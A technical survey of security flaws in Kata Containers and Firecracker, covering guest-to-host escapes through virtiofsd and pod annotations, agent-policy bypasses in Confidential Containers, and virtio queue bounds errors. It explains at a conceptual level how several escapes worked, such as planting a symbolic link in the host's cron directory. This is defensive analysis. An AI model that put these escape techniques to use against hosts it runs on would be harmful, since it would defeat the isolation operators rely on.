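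A second researcher, ajxchapman, reached host files by another route in the same period. Atlassian had invited outsiders to attack its planned use of Kata in Bitbucket Pipelines, a service that runs customers' build jobs. *BitBucket Pipelines Kata Containers Virtual Machine Escape* describes a flaw, CVE-2020-28914, that let processes in the guest write to volumes the host had shared as read-only. In Atlassian's test environment, a malicious build job could use the flaw to write data it partly controlled to any file on the host as root. This is also an escape, though its full effect depended on how Atlassian had set up the service. The Kata developers fixed the flaw.

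Before release 4.0.0, the runtime also loaded a configuration file from whatever path a pod's settings named, which could let the pod's creator execute code on the host, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-50540* (2026).

### The guest's disk again, in 2026

In February 2026, the Kata project published CVE-2026-24834, a flaw that again let a container change the guest's system files and become guest root. The attacker needed the same permission to create device files. The device restrictions added after 2020 evidently did not block the container's access to the disk holding those system files.

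The VMM maps the image file directly into the guest's memory, and the guest kernel uses that memory as its root disk. The guest writes to this disk with processor instructions that store values in memory, so the VMM receives no request that it could refuse. With an ordinary virtual disk, the guest puts each write in a queue, and the VMM can refuse it.

The guest kernel should have blocked the writes itself. Linux makes such a disk read-only if its driver has marked the memory as read-only. According to GCVE's *Kata Container to Guest micro VM privilege escalation* (2026), the driver for virtio-pmem, the virtio standard's version of this kind of disk, never marked the memory, so the disk stayed writable even though Kata meant it to be read-only.

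The maintainers believe the host and other guests were safe because of how Cloud Hypervisor maps the image. With its discard_writes option on, Cloud Hypervisor opens the file read-only and maps it privately, so a guest's changes go into separate copies of the affected memory. The guest sees its changes, which is why the attack works, but the file on the host stays the same, and the copies disappear when the virtual machine restarts. An attacker can no longer use one guest to infect the next, as was possible in 2020.

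The maintainers make an exception for QEMU on arm64 processors. QEMU emulates this kind of disk as an NVDIMM, a memory module that keeps its contents without power, and it has no read-only mode for NVDIMMs on arm64. The maintainers believe a guest's write could therefore reach the image file, which would bring back the effect of CVE-2020-2025. They did not report testing this, so operators of shared arm64 hosts have reason to check that guests cannot change the image.

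The maintainers' argument also covers only the image file. Guest root puts an attacker in a much better position to attack the host in other ways, and GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers package* lists a flaw from the same year that lets an attacker with guest root gain host root through virtiofsd.

The two disk flaws have almost the same preconditions and effect, but their published severity scores differ widely. SUSE (2026) lists CVE-2026-24834 at 9.3 from GitHub and 8.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). CVE-2020-2023 received 3.8 from Palo Alto Networks and 6.3 from the NVD. The difference comes from how the scorers judged the value of guest root, and it does not show that the newer flaw is far more dangerous.

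Release 3.27.0 fixed CVE-2026-24834. Operators can also drop CAP_MKNOD from their containers, which would have blocked both disk attacks. Avrahami recommended this in 2020, since few containers need to create device files.

### When the host is the attacker

Some customers want protection from the cloud company that runs their code, or from anyone who breaks into its machines. Confidential Containers, a project built on Kata, runs their pods in virtual machines whose memory the processor encrypts. AMD's version of this technology is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. The host can start and stop these guests but cannot read their memory.

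The host still runs the Kata runtime, which sends requests to the agent. If the agent carried out every request, the host could bypass the encryption by opening a shell inside the customer's container. Red Hat, which sells a version of Kata for its OpenShift platform, describes everything on the host as untrusted in this setting, so the agent needs protection from the runtime.

The agent policy provides this protection by specifying which requests the agent may accept and with which arguments. Kata Containers' *How to use the Kata Agent Policy* explains that the agent checks every request against the policy before acting on it and rejects any that are not allowed. Policies are written in Rego, a language for such rules, usually by a tool called genpolicy, which combines a standard set of rules with data about one pod, such as its container images and commands. Microsoft's *Security policy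 for Confidential Containers on Azure Kubernetes Service* gives the example of a rule that rejects a new container if its command line, storage mounts or environment variables differ from those expected.

The host delivers the policy to the guest, so the customer needs a way to detect a substitute. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* describes how the company's product Contrast does this:

1. The customer generates the policy on a trusted machine and puts it in a document called initdata, which travels with the pod's definition.
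2. The Kata runtime computes a hash of the document, a short fingerprint that changes if the document does. It gives the hash to the processor when it starts the virtual machine.
3. A program in the guest computes the hash again and compares it with the one the processor holds. If they match, the program passes the policy to the agent.
4. The guest sends the customer's verification service an attestation report, a statement from the processor that includes the hash. The service issues certificates only if the hash is on the customer's list.

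A dishonest host can still start a guest with a weaker policy and a matching hash, but that guest will fail the last check and receive no certificates.

Even a correctly enforced policy in Contrast lets the host start containers in any order, leave some out, or omit environment variables. The policy also does not check the contents of volumes other than the container's root volume. Edgeless Systems warns that anyone with permission to view the pods can read the policy, including any secrets the customer has put in environment variables.

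### Flaws in the agent policy

Four published flaws let a hostile host get around the agent policy or its verification. The attacker starts on the host and tries to get into the guest, so these flaws are not escapes. They do not matter to operators who use Kata only to protect the host from its guests.

CVE-2025-58354 affected the comparison of hashes on Intel TDX. The guest depends on the host for input and output, and the host could make selected operations fail so that the guest skipped the comparison and continued when it should have stopped. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-58354* (2025), the host could then run any workload and have it pass attestation as a legitimate one. Release 3.21.0 fixed the flaw.

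The official score of 6.9 looks too low because it assumes no loss of confidentiality. A verification service uses attestation to decide which workloads may have a customer's secrets, so an impostor that passes attestation could presumably collect them.

CVE-2026-41326 involved the CopyFile request, which can create symbolic links as well as ordinary files. The request has one field for the destination path and another for the data, which for a link is the location it points to. Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In github.com/kata-containers/kata-containers* explains that the policy checked that the path was inside the shared directory but did not check the data field. A host could therefore create a permitted link that led out of the directory and write through it to the container's own files. By replacing programs that the customer's workload would later run, the host could steal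 data from inside the encrypted guest.

This flaw reverses the roles in the 2020 mounting flaw, with the host placing the link and the guest following it. NVD's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026) lists releases 3.4.0 to 3.28.0 as affected. Customers were exposed if they used the standard genpolicy rules and relied on them to protect their container images from the host. Three people found the flaw independently.

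*CVE-2026-41326* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the maintainers' notice and the patch, which adds three rules. A link may not sit at the top level of the shared directory, its target must be a relative path, and the target may not contain the parent-directory element "..". The rules break some unusual volumes, but the patch's developer expected the common Kubernetes types to be unaffected. Release 3.29.0 contains the fix.

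In August 2026, the project disclosed CVE-2026-77176, another gap in the genpolicy rules, which checked the mounts and storage in a CreateContainer request too loosely. Huber (2026) writes in *CVE-2026-77176* that a malicious host operator could mount container files over sensitive locations or supply their own content, and so expose confidential data or feed false input to the workload. Huber calls these "host locations", but the attacker already controls the host, and the title of the original report refers to paths in the guest. MITRE's *CVE-2026-77176* (2026) gives a score of 8.1. Huber announced the fix for release 4.1.0.

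The mildest of the four, CVE-2026-64676, involved two requests that the agent never checked against the policy. Both came with mem-agent, an optional feature for managing the guest's memory. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64676 Detail*, a host could use them to slow the guest, for example by forcing it to move memory to disk, but could not read the guest's data or run code. The feature is off by default, and a host can already slow a guest by giving it less processor time. Release 4.0.0 added the missing checks.

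Fixing the two genpolicy flaws takes more than installing a new Kata release, because the faulty rules are also in the policy document attached to each existing pod definition. Customers have to regenerate their policies with the corrected tool and replace the old hashes on their verification service's list. If the old hashes remain, a hostile host can still start guests with the old rules and pass attestation.

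## Kata Containers: file sharing through virtio-fs

In May 2026, the Kata project disclosed two flaws that expose the host through virtiofsd, the host process that serves a shared directory to the guest. One lets an attacker who has root in the guest run code as root on the host. Through the other, anyone who can create pods can read and write any file on the host. Release 3.31.0 fixed both.

### From a path in the guest to a system call on the host

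Suppose a program in a Kata container creates a file in a directory that the host shares with the guest. The request goes through these steps:

1. The program makes a system call to the guest kernel and gives the file's path.
2. The guest kernel works through the path one directory at a time and follows any symbolic links itself. It also checks whether the program's user may write there.
3. The virtio-fs driver in the guest kernel turns the operation into a message in FUSE, a protocol that lets an ordinary program serve a file system. The message contains a code for the operation, a number that stands for the directory, and the new file's name.
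4. The driver puts the message in a queue in shared memory. The VMM gave virtiofsd access to this memory when the virtual machine started, so virtiofsd reads the queue directly.
5. virtiofsd finds the host directory that matches the number, makes the system call that creates the file, and returns the result through the queue.

FUSE normally connects a kernel to a program on the same machine. The kernel sends the requests, and the program that answers them can rely on well-formed requests. In virtio-fs, the guest is the client and the host is the server, according to the Linux documentation hosted by Android KVM. The requests therefore come from the guest, which Kata treats as untrusted, and a host process with more privileges than the guest carries them out.

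virtiofsd normally runs as root because the files in a container belong to many users. When a database in the guest creates a file, virtiofsd has to create one on the host with the same owner. The manual for virtiofsd explains that the process gives up most of root's powers at startup but keeps eight or nine of them. These include changing a file's owner, ignoring file permissions and creating device files.

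virtiofsd also cannot tell which guest user is behind a request. A 2019 draft of the virtio standard, discussed at the standards body OASIS, leaves this check to the guest's driver, and the host accepts whatever user number the driver sends. According to virtiofsd's security guide, which Ersek quoted on a developers' mailing list, guests have root access to the shared directory by design, because a container's root file system would not work otherwise. The main thing left for virtiofsd to enforce is the edge of that directory.

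### Confining virtiofsd

By default, virtiofsd moves into its own mount namespace and makes the shared directory its root directory. This protects the host because Linux resolves paths that begin with a slash from the process's root directory. If a hostile guest gets virtiofsd to open "/etc/passwd", virtiofsd looks for that file inside the shared directory. virtiofsd also runs in its own PID and network namespaces.

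A weaker sandbox mode changes the root directory without creating namespaces. Developers added it for running virtiofsd inside a container, which already has namespaces but lacks permission to create more. According to QEMU's *virtiofsd* manual, the process can still see the host container's mounts in this mode, but its seccomp filter stops it from changing them. Virtiofsd can also run with no sandbox, which is listed in the manual as "not recommended".

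A seccomp filter also restricts virtiofsd. By default, the host kernel kills the process if it makes a system call that the filter does not allow. Like the filter on gVisor's Sentry, this one cannot block a call based on the file name, so it cannot replace the changed root directory.

Operators can reduce virtiofsd's rights further by running it as an ordinary user in a user namespace where it only appears to be root. The guest then cannot create device files in the shared directory, and virtiofsd has to keep many more files open. With the read-only option, virtiofsd refuses all writes from the guest. The security guide also recommends a separate file system for the shared directory, since a guest could otherwise fill the host's disk.

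In 2022, a user on the project's mailing list asked for a mode that would confine each file operation without namespaces. virtio-fs' *virtiofsd* records a discussion of two Linux features for this: openat2, a system call that can refuse paths leading out of a directory, and Landlock, which lets a process give up access to everything outside chosen directories. One participant doubted that this was necessary, because a virtiofsd process inside a container could only affect that container. That argument does not apply when virtiofsd runs directly on the host.

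### Older flaws in virtiofsd

CVE-2020-35517 arose because virtiofsd did not always check what kind of file it was opening. Opening a device file gives access to the hardware it represents, such as a disk. virtiofsd relied on the guest's driver not to send it requests to open device files, because when a guest program opens one, the guest kernel handles it with the guest's own hardware and sends nothing to the host.

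*CVE-2020-35517 QEMU* (Pandit, 2021) describes how a privileged guest user could create a device file in the shared directory and use it to access the host's devices. The changed root directory does not by itself stop this, because the device file is inside the shared directory. The attacker might be able to read and write any file on the host.

Stefan Hajnoczi of Red Hat wrote a fix that checks a file's type before opening it. Hajnoczi (2021), in *[PATCH v4 0/3] virtiofsd*, calls it a short-term solution, since an attacker who took over virtiofsd could still open device files. QEMU's developers later found the same mistake, CVE-2023-2861, in their server for the 9p protocol. According to QEMU's *9pfs*, it affects only setups the developers consider unsafe, such as some that run QEMU as root.

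CVE-2022-0358 had a smaller effect. In directories with a particular group setting, virtiofsd could create files that belonged to the wrong group. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2022-0358*, an unprivileged guest user might use this to gain rights inside the guest, and a malicious user with an account on the host might use the resulting file there. QEMU merged the fix in January 2022 (Red Hat, *CVE-2022-0358 QEMU*, 2022).

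All of these flaws were in C programs that are part of QEMU. The current virtiofsd is a separate program written in Rust, but none of the flaws was a memory error that Rust would have prevented.

### CVE-2026-47243: from guest root to host root

Kata has an older runtime written in Go and a newer one, runtime-rs, written in Rust. On 21 May 2026, Kata's vulnerability management team announced that the Rust runtime started virtiofsd as root with its sandbox and seccomp filter turned off (Bombo, 2026, *CVE-2026-47243*).

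The Go runtime seems to have left virtiofsd's sandbox and filter on. GitHub's *Kata Containers have VM Escape via virtiofsd Argument Injection* (2026) reproduces the Go runtime's code for building virtiofsd's command line. This code passes no argument for either, so virtiofsd would use its safe defaults. The Rust runtime's developers evidently did not carry this protection over.

The missing sandbox exposed a flaw in how virtiofsd handled requests to create symbolic links. Each request contains the link's name and target. The name should be a plain file name inside the directory that the request identifies, but virtiofsd also accepted an absolute path, which begins with a slash. Linux resolves an absolute path from the process's root directory and ignores the directory in the request. Because the sandbox was off, virtiofsd's root directory was that of the host.

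An attacker could therefore create links owned by host root in sensitive host directories. In the default sandbox, the same request would have created a link inside the shared directory, or failed.

The guest's driver would never send such a request, because the guest kernel checks paths before it contacts the host, as GitHub's *Kata guest escape* (2026) explains. But an attacker with guest root controls the whole guest, including the driver. The attacker can take the virtio-fs device away from the driver and write messages directly into the queue, which bypasses any checks in the driver without changing the guest kernel.

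In 2021, Hajnoczi judged that the device-file flaw was exploitable through a modified driver but not from the guest's user space. The 2026 demonstration showed that a program with full guest root can reach virtiofsd without the driver, though an unprivileged program must still go through the guest kernel. Red Hat's general rule for virtio devices is that the host side must validate every request and must not assume that the driver follows the standard.

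As with Horn's renaming flaw in gVisor, an attacker can succeed by putting something at the right path, even a symbolic link that contains no code. In the demonstration, the link appeared in a directory where cron, the host's scheduler, looks for jobs. It pointed to a file that the guest controlled, and cron ran the file's instructions as host root.

The evidence in GitHub's advisory is a file on the host, dated 11 May 2026, that contains root's user ID. The host's cron wrote the file, not the guest or virtiofsd, which shows that the attacker had achieved a full escape with code execution on the host, rather than just the ability to create links.

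The researchers ran the test container in privileged mode, which gives a container nearly all of root's powers, to imitate an attacker who already had guest root. An attacker in an ordinary container could not reach the host through this flaw alone and would first need something like the guest-disk flaw that Kata had fixed in release 3.27.0. On an older release with the Rust runtime and Cloud Hypervisor, the two flaws together might have let an attacker in a container gain root on the host.

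Some operators remove this first obstacle by letting customers run privileged containers, because they expect the virtual machine to contain them. On these operators' systems, CVE-2026-47243 alone was enough for a complete escape.

The affected setups used the Rust runtime with its file-sharing option set to "virtio-fs". According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026), the escape worked with both QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor. The test used a configuration file that Kata supplies for QEMU, with the debugging console off.

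OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) lists every release before 3.31.0 as affected, back to the 1.9 series. This is too broad for most operators, because the range starts from "unknown" and ignores which runtime they used. *Kata Containers 4.0.0 Brings You a New Rust Runtime* (Vancsa, 2026) reports that the Go runtime was the default until release 4.0.0 in July 2026, so the fix came about two months before most new installations would have started using the Rust runtime.

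Operators can also check a running host for the weak setting, because virtiofsd's command line shows the arguments that turn off the sandbox and the filter.

### Pod annotations

An annotation is a named piece of text attached to a pod's definition in Kubernetes. Kubernetes passes it on without interpreting it, and other programs can read it as a setting. Kata uses annotations to change settings for individual pods without reconfiguring the whole host. Red Hat's *Re-enable virtiofsd annotations for Kata* describes a legitimate use, setting the number of virtiofsd threads for one pod.

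Annotations are a risk because a customer may write the pod's definition, while the program that reads them runs as root on the host. In 2020, Kata's maintainers discovered that some annotations could name a program on the host for the runtime to execute. According to OSV's *CVE-2020-27151* (2020), anyone with access to the cluster could use this to run host programs as root on its machines.

Kata Containers' *Some kata-runtime annotations can execute arbitrary code* records the maintainers' disagreement over the fix. Peng Tao argued that annotations were meant for cloud providers, who check everything a customer submits, and never for customers. Tao wanted them off by default, but Christophe de Dinechin disagreed, having found the flaw while looking for a way to give individual workloads their own kernel boot options.

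De Dinechin proposed a list of acceptable values for each setting that named a program, which would be empty unless an administrator filled it. Tao replied that this was incomplete because many other settings could also cause harm, and somebody would have to review each one. Another maintainer suggested that clusters also have a service that rejects unsafe pod definitions before Kata receives them.

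CVE-2026-44210 largely supports Tao's objection. By release 3.28.0, Kata's default configuration permitted four annotations, one of which supplied extra arguments for virtiofsd. The runtime checked the annotation's name against the list of permitted names but appended the arguments to virtiofsd's command line without checking them.

virtiofsd still accepted an old-style option for choosing the shared directory, and this option overrode the runtime's choice. A pod's creator could therefore make virtiofsd share the host's entire file system and turn off its sandbox. Another permitted annotation set the guest's kernel boot options, the use that de Dinechin had wanted to support. With it, the attacker could switch on a debugging console and get a root shell in the guest. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026), the attacker could then read or write any file on the host, including the file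 of password hashes.

This attacker starts outside the sandbox, with permission to create pods through Kubernetes. Code already inside a guest normally cannot use the flaw, because the runtime reads the annotations before the virtual machine starts. To use it, that code would have to steal credentials for creating another pod. The outside attacker does not have to defeat the guest kernel or exploit a bug to get guest root, because the annotations provide it.

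The flaw's severity therefore depends on what customers may submit. A shared cluster that accepts whole pod definitions is exposed, but a service that accepts only code and writes the pod definitions itself is not, as long as customers cannot influence the annotations. In a cluster with few restrictions, pod creators can often already mount host directories into ordinary containers, so the flaw gives them little extra access. It does the most damage where the operator has forbidden such mounts and relies on Kata for the remaining isolation.

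The public demonstration relied on a directory that the researchers had created on the host beforehand. Kata's agent needs this directory because it looks for the container's files in a new place after the shared directory changes. The researchers describe creating it beforehand as a convenience and suggest that a real attacker could create it from another container or pod. This is plausible, but they did not demonstrate it, and a container in the same pod would seem to need such a directory for its own files first. The test showed that the guest could read the host's files once the container was running.

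Release 3.31.0 also fixed this flaw. Operators who need to keep an older release can remove the virtiofsd annotation from the permitted list, though they lose adjustments for individual pods. A related flaw, which let a pod's settings name the runtime's configuration file, remained in 3.31.0 and was fixed in 4.0.0.

### A bug and a weak default in each case

| | CVE-2026-47243 | CVE-2026-44210 |
|---|---|---|
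| Attacker starts with | Guest root | Permission to create pods |
| Weak default | The Rust runtime turned off virtiofsd's sandbox and filter | Pod creators could supply arguments to virtiofsd |
| Bug | virtiofsd accepted an absolute path as a link's name | The runtime did not check the arguments |
| Effect | Code execution as host root | Reading and writing any host file |
| Score from OSV | 9.2 | 5.8 |
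| Score from GitLab | 8.7 | 8.8 |

Better defaults would have made both bugs much less serious. With virtiofsd's normal sandbox, the absolute path would not have led out of the shared directory. If the virtiofsd annotation had been off by default, the unchecked arguments would have endangered only operators who enabled it.

The sandbox would not have been enough to stop CVE-2026-44210, even if the attacker had been unable to turn it off. It confines virtiofsd to the shared directory, and the attacker had made the whole host file system the shared directory. virtiofsd was using the settings it received from the runtime, so the runtime had to provide the protection.

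OSV scores the two flaws far apart, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026) scores that flaw slightly higher than the other. The discrepancy comes mostly from their use of different CVSS versions. OSV uses version 4, which scores harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. Its entry for CVE-2026-44210 records no harm to Kata itself, only to the host. GitLab uses version 3.1 and records high harm without that division. For an operator who accepts pod definitions from customers, CVE-2026-44210 is the more urgent of the two because the attacker needs much less to begin with.

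### Doing without the shared directory

If Kata gives a container its files on a block device instead, the host needs no virtiofsd for them. Neither of the 2026 attacks would work in a pod without virtiofsd.

The main drawback of using disks instead of a shared directory is the loss of live sharing. Two kernels cannot safely write to the same ordinary disk file system at once, so the host and the guest, or two pods, cannot both work in one directory. Kubernetes also delivers passwords and configuration files as small host directories that it may update while a pod is running. Without a shared directory, something has to copy these files into the guest, and copy them again after each change. The host must also store container images in a form it can present as disks, while containerd's default storage method produces directories. Cloud Native Now's *Rust Rewrite Readies Kata Containers for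 Agent Sandboxing* reports that release 4.0.0 improved Kata's handling of block storage.

Using block devices also depends on the runtime choosing the right one. Cybersecurity Help's *Exposure of Resource to Wrong Sphere in Kata Containers* describes CVE-2026-24054, in which a malformed or empty container image made the runtime mishandle devices, which could leave the host's disk read-only. An attacker could disable the host this way but gained no access to its files, so this was an isolation weakness rather than an escape.

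The older 9p protocol is no longer a practical alternative. Zvonko (2024) announced that Kata planned to deprecate it from release 3.13. The protocol also exposes the same kinds of file operations to the guest as virtio-fs does.

Dragonball, the default VMM since release 4.0.0, has a built-in file server, so it needs no separate virtiofsd. CVE-2026-47243 covers only the standalone virtiofsd. But the host still has to process a hostile guest's file requests, and the virtio-fs project warns that doing so inside the VMM may result in poor isolation.

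virtio-fs' *[virtiofsd] Issue opened* (2022) describes one reason for this. A developer who tried to merge virtiofsd into Cloud Hypervisor could not sandbox the file server alone, because virtiofsd's usual sandbox changes the root directory and namespaces of the whole process, which would include the VMM. Confining the file server separately is even harder in Dragonball, because Dragonball runs inside the runtime's own process. A bug in its file server could give an attacker control of a process that also manages the virtual machine and, in a normal installation, has root on the host.

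## Firecracker: emulated devices and the jailer

Firecracker shares no host directories with its guests, so it has no equivalent of virtiofsd to attack. A hostile guest can reach only a few emulated devices. AWS wrote at launch that these were a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. The developers have since added others, including a virtual socket that connects guest programs to host programs.

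Firecracker had three flaws with CVE numbers before 2026, going by the list at Vulners, and 2026 brought at least three more flaws.

| Flaw | Part at fault | What the attacker needs | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-18960 | Virtual socket device | Control of a guest that uses the device | Crash of the VMM, possibly control of it | Releases 0.18.1 and 0.19.1 |
| CVE-2020-16843 | Network device | A way to send the guest heavy traffic | Loss of incoming traffic | Releases 0.20.1 and 0.21.2 |
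| CVE-2020-27174 | Serial console | Access to the VMM's standard input | Exhaustion of host memory | Releases 0.21.3 and 0.22.1 |
| CVE-2026-1386 | Jailer | A host account that can write to jail directories | Overwriting host files | Releases 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-5747 | PCI transport | Guest root, with the transport switched on | Crash of the VMM, possibly code execution on the host | Releases 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 |
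| Pull request 5956 | Jailer on arm64 | A way to place a link in a jail directory | Writing to a host file and changing its owner | By September 2026 |

### How a virtio queue works

Firecracker's disk, network card and virtual socket all exchange data with the guest through virtio queues. OASIS's *virtio v1.3* defines the usual kind of queue as three tables in the guest's own memory. To send a network packet, guest and VMM go through these steps:

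1. The guest's driver writes the packet somewhere in guest memory.
2. The driver fills in a descriptor, a 16-byte entry with the packet's address, its length, some flags and, if the data continues elsewhere, the number of another descriptor.
3. It writes the descriptor's number into the second table, the available ring, and raises that ring's counter.
4. It notifies the VMM.
5. The VMM reads the descriptor, fetches the packet from the address given there and sends it out through the host.
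6. The VMM writes the descriptor's number into the third table, the used ring, so that the driver knows it can reuse the memory.

For incoming packets, the guest supplies empty buffers in the same way, and the VMM writes into them. A bad address can therefore make the VMM read from the wrong place for outgoing packets or write to the wrong place for incoming ones.

The guest chooses the address and length in every descriptor, so the VMM has to check each one itself. The processor's second address table keeps guest code inside its allotted memory, but it gives no protection here because the VMM, an ordinary host process with memory of its own, makes the access.

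A guest with 128 MiB of memory has 134,217,728 bytes, numbered from zero. For a buffer that starts at address *a* and has length *l*, the VMM must confirm that *a* + *l* is at most 134,217,728. If the guest offers a buffer of 1,526 bytes at address 134,217,000, the last 798 bytes fall outside guest memory. A VMM that checked only the start address would access whatever its own process keeps next to the guest's memory. The sum can also overflow, because addresses have 64 bits and adding a modest length to an address near the maximum can wrap round to a small number that passes the check.

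The standard forbids drivers from building descriptor chains that loop or are longer than the queue. A hostile driver can ignore this, so the VMM has to count the descriptors as it follows a chain. The VMM also cannot assume a particular layout, because a 1,514-byte packet with its 12-byte header may arrive in one, two or more descriptors.

The guest can keep running on one processor core while the VMM works on another. If the VMM checks a descriptor's length in shared memory and then reads it again to use it, the guest may have changed it in between. A VMM can prevent this by copying the descriptor into private memory, then checking and using only that copy.

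### What Rust cannot check

AWS decided in autumn 2017 to write Firecracker in Rust, and said at launch that Rust guarantees memory safety and prevents buffer overflows. As with Go, this guarantee covers only the language's own objects.

The Rust compiler cannot, however, prove anything about what a guest does to its memory, because it does not have the guest's program. The VMM obtains a large region of memory from the host kernel and gives it to KVM, after which the guest can change any byte of it at any moment. Developers access this region through raw addresses. Rust allows reads and writes through such addresses only in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to make sure that each address is valid, as with Go's "unsafe" package in gVisor.

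Developers reduce the risk by gathering this code into small libraries that check addresses for the rest of the program. Firecracker uses several libraries from rust-vmm, a project that shares components among VMMs. The security company X41 (2023) audited that project's code and described it as highly robust and secure.

The audit is good evidence about the shared components, but a sound library does not protect a VMM from its own mistakes, such as checking the wrong length or relying on a check after the guest has changed the checked values. The audit also predates Firecracker's PCI code, where the 2026 overflow appeared.

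C programs have the same kinds of mistake. In 2026, QEMU's developers fixed CVE-2026-50626, which let a guest set a queue size larger than the array QEMU had allocated for the queue. The fix, QEMU's *virtio*, rejects such a size and marks the device as broken. Rust's bounds checks would probably have caught an overrun of an ordinary array like QEMU's and stopped the program, but they don't cover access through a raw address into guest memory.

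### The 2019 overflow in the virtual socket

The first memory flaw with a CVE number in a Firecracker device was in the virtual socket, or vsock. The maintainers' notice, *CVE-2019-18960* (sandreim, 2019), attributes it to a logical error in the bounds check on the device's descriptors. A malicious guest could make Firecracker read or write the part of its own memory that directly follows a region of guest memory. One would expect this result from a check that covers the start of a buffer but not its full length.

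Reads could extend 64 KiB past the end. A host kernel setting for network buffers limited writes, and the maintainers expected that limit to be between a few hundred KiB and a few MiB. An attacker could thus have reached a large stretch of memory, which would have mattered if the VMM kept anything useful there.

The flaw affected only releases 0.18.0 and 0.19.0, and only microVMs with a vsock device that both the guest and the host were actively using. The maintainers expected it to cause a crash in most cases but could not rule out that an attacker might run code inside the Firecracker process.

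Valentina Palmiotti and colleagues at the security company Grapl later tried to do so. Their attempts ran into guard pages, which are stretches of memory that stop a program when it touches them. The forum commenter insanitybit, who describes the work as their own company's, writes that the team could not exploit the bug and would have needed further vulnerabilities.

This is encouraging but does not prove that the bug was harmless. Solar Designer, who reported the attempt to a security mailing list in 2022, noted that some of the guard pages had an unknown origin. Nobody had established whether they appeared on every platform or only by chance on the machines Grapl tested. Solar Designer suggested finding out and, if necessary, making the guard pages reliable, which could also protect against other bugs.

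INCIBE's *CVE-2019-18960* (2019) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. That seems too high for an attack that required control of a guest and an optional device in active use, and that a professional team failed to complete.

### Two denial-of-service flaws in 2020

The 2020 flaws could stop a service but not expose data. *CVE-2020-16843* (Iorga, 2020) describes a freeze in the emulated network card under heavy incoming traffic. If the host's queue for the card and the guest's receive queue were both full, the card stopped delivering packets and could not recover. A microVM with only one network card permanently lost its incoming connection.

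An outsider who could send packets to the guest might have caused this without running any code in it. Ordinary TCP traffic would rarely cause it, because TCP senders slow down when packets get lost.

Firecracker's serial console, a simple text connection to the guest, stored incoming text in a buffer with no size limit. *CVE-2020-27174* (Iordache, 2020) reports that someone who wrote to Firecracker's standard input fast enough could use up host memory and leave too little for other microVMs. Output from the guest could not trigger the flaw, so it mattered only to operators who passed console input from untrusted users to Firecracker. A memory limit on the process would have contained the damage.

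### CVE-2026-5747: changing the queue after the check

Before a driver can use a queue, it must give the VMM the locations of the three tables and the number of entries in the queue. It does this by writing to the device's configuration registers. It then signals that it is ready, and the VMM activates the device. Activation is the natural time to check that all three tables fit inside guest memory, because a well-behaved driver will not change the settings while the device is running.

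On 7 April 2026, AWS disclosed that in one part of Firecracker, the guest could still modify these registers after activation. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes the result as an out-of-bounds memory write, which might let an attacker with root access in the guest crash the VMM or run code on the host.

AWS does not name the register responsible, but changing the queue's size, for example, can defeat the check. The virtio standard sets the length of each table according to the number of entries in the queue. The length of each of the two rings also includes a fixed six bytes for three two-byte fields, one of which is the counter.

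| Table | Who writes to it | Bytes for *n* entries | *n* = 256 | *n* = 32,768, the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor table | Guest | 16*n* | 4,096 | 524,288 |
| Available ring | Guest | 6 + 2*n* | 518 | 65,542 |
| Used ring | VMM | 6 + 8*n* | 2,054 | 262,150 |

If the guest declares 256 entries and places the used ring so that its 2,054 bytes end exactly where guest memory ends, the check correctly passes. To return a buffer, the VMM divides the ring's counter, *c*, by the queue size, *n*, and uses the remainder as the position in the ring. Each entry takes 8 bytes and the first starts after 4 bytes of other fields, so the VMM writes at byte 4 + 8 × (*c* mod *n*).

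When the counter reaches 300, the remainder is 44 and the VMM writes at byte 356, inside the ring. If the guest has meanwhile raised the size to 32,768, the remainder is 300 and the VMM writes at byte 2,404, which is 350 bytes past the end of the area it checked and outside guest memory. As the counter rises further, the writes can land up to about 254 KiB past the end.

The original check was correct for 256 entries but did not cover a ring of 32,768. A VMM can avoid the problem by refusing changes to an active queue, keeping a private copy of the settings it checked, or rechecking them whenever they change.

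A queue size of zero would instead make the VMM try to divide by zero, which stops a Rust program. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) classifies the flaw as both an out-of-bounds write and a division by zero, which supports the view that the queue size was among the settings a guest could change.

The flaw affected releases 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and release 1.15.0, on both x86 and arm64 processors. It was in the PCI transport, which lets a guest find and configure its devices over PCI, the standard bus for connecting devices inside a computer. Firecracker uses this transport only if the operator starts it with a specific option. By default, it uses the older MMIO transport, which AWS found was unaffected. With MMIO, the guest configures devices through registers at agreed memory addresses. Operators who could not upgrade could return to MMIO, but disk and network access would be somewhat slower.

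Code execution on the host required additional preconditions. AWS gives as examples a custom guest kernel and specific configurations of snapshots, which are saved microVMs that an operator can resume later. It does not explain why either is necessary. Services that let customers supply their own kernel, or that start guests from snapshots, had the most reason to upgrade quickly. For other services, the likely harm was a crash that affected only the attacker's own microVM.

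AWS said the flaw affected no AWS service but did not explain why. It credited the AI company Anthropic with reporting the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) lists exploitation as "none", which means there are no known attacks and no public demonstration.

This flaw and the 2019 overflow were both in optional parts of Firecracker, so an operator who gave guests only a disk and a network card over the default transport would have avoided them. Earlier releases were unaffected by either flaw or by the network freeze of 2020, so all three were in fairly new code. The small device list that AWS advertised at launch does seem to protect guests, but each feature an operator switches on reduces that protection.

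### What the jailer does as root

If a device bug gives an attacker control of the VMM, the jailer's preparations limit what they can do next. According to *The jailer* (2021), the jailer first validates the microVM's identifier and all the paths it received, then closes every open file it inherited except standard input, output and error. Otherwise, Firecracker might start with a working handle to a host file, and changing the root directory would not close that handle.

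The jailer then creates a directory for the microVM and copies the Firecracker program into it. Linux normally keeps one copy of a program file in memory for all the processes that run it. According to Firecracker's documentation, a separate copy for each microVM ensures that a new process shares no memory with other Firecracker processes.

The jailer next limits the process to 2,048 open files, unless the operator chooses another number, and places it in any cgroups the operator has specified. It then enters a new mount namespace, makes the microVM's directory the root of the file tree and detaches the old tree. If the old tree stayed attached, a process with root privileges could get back to it.

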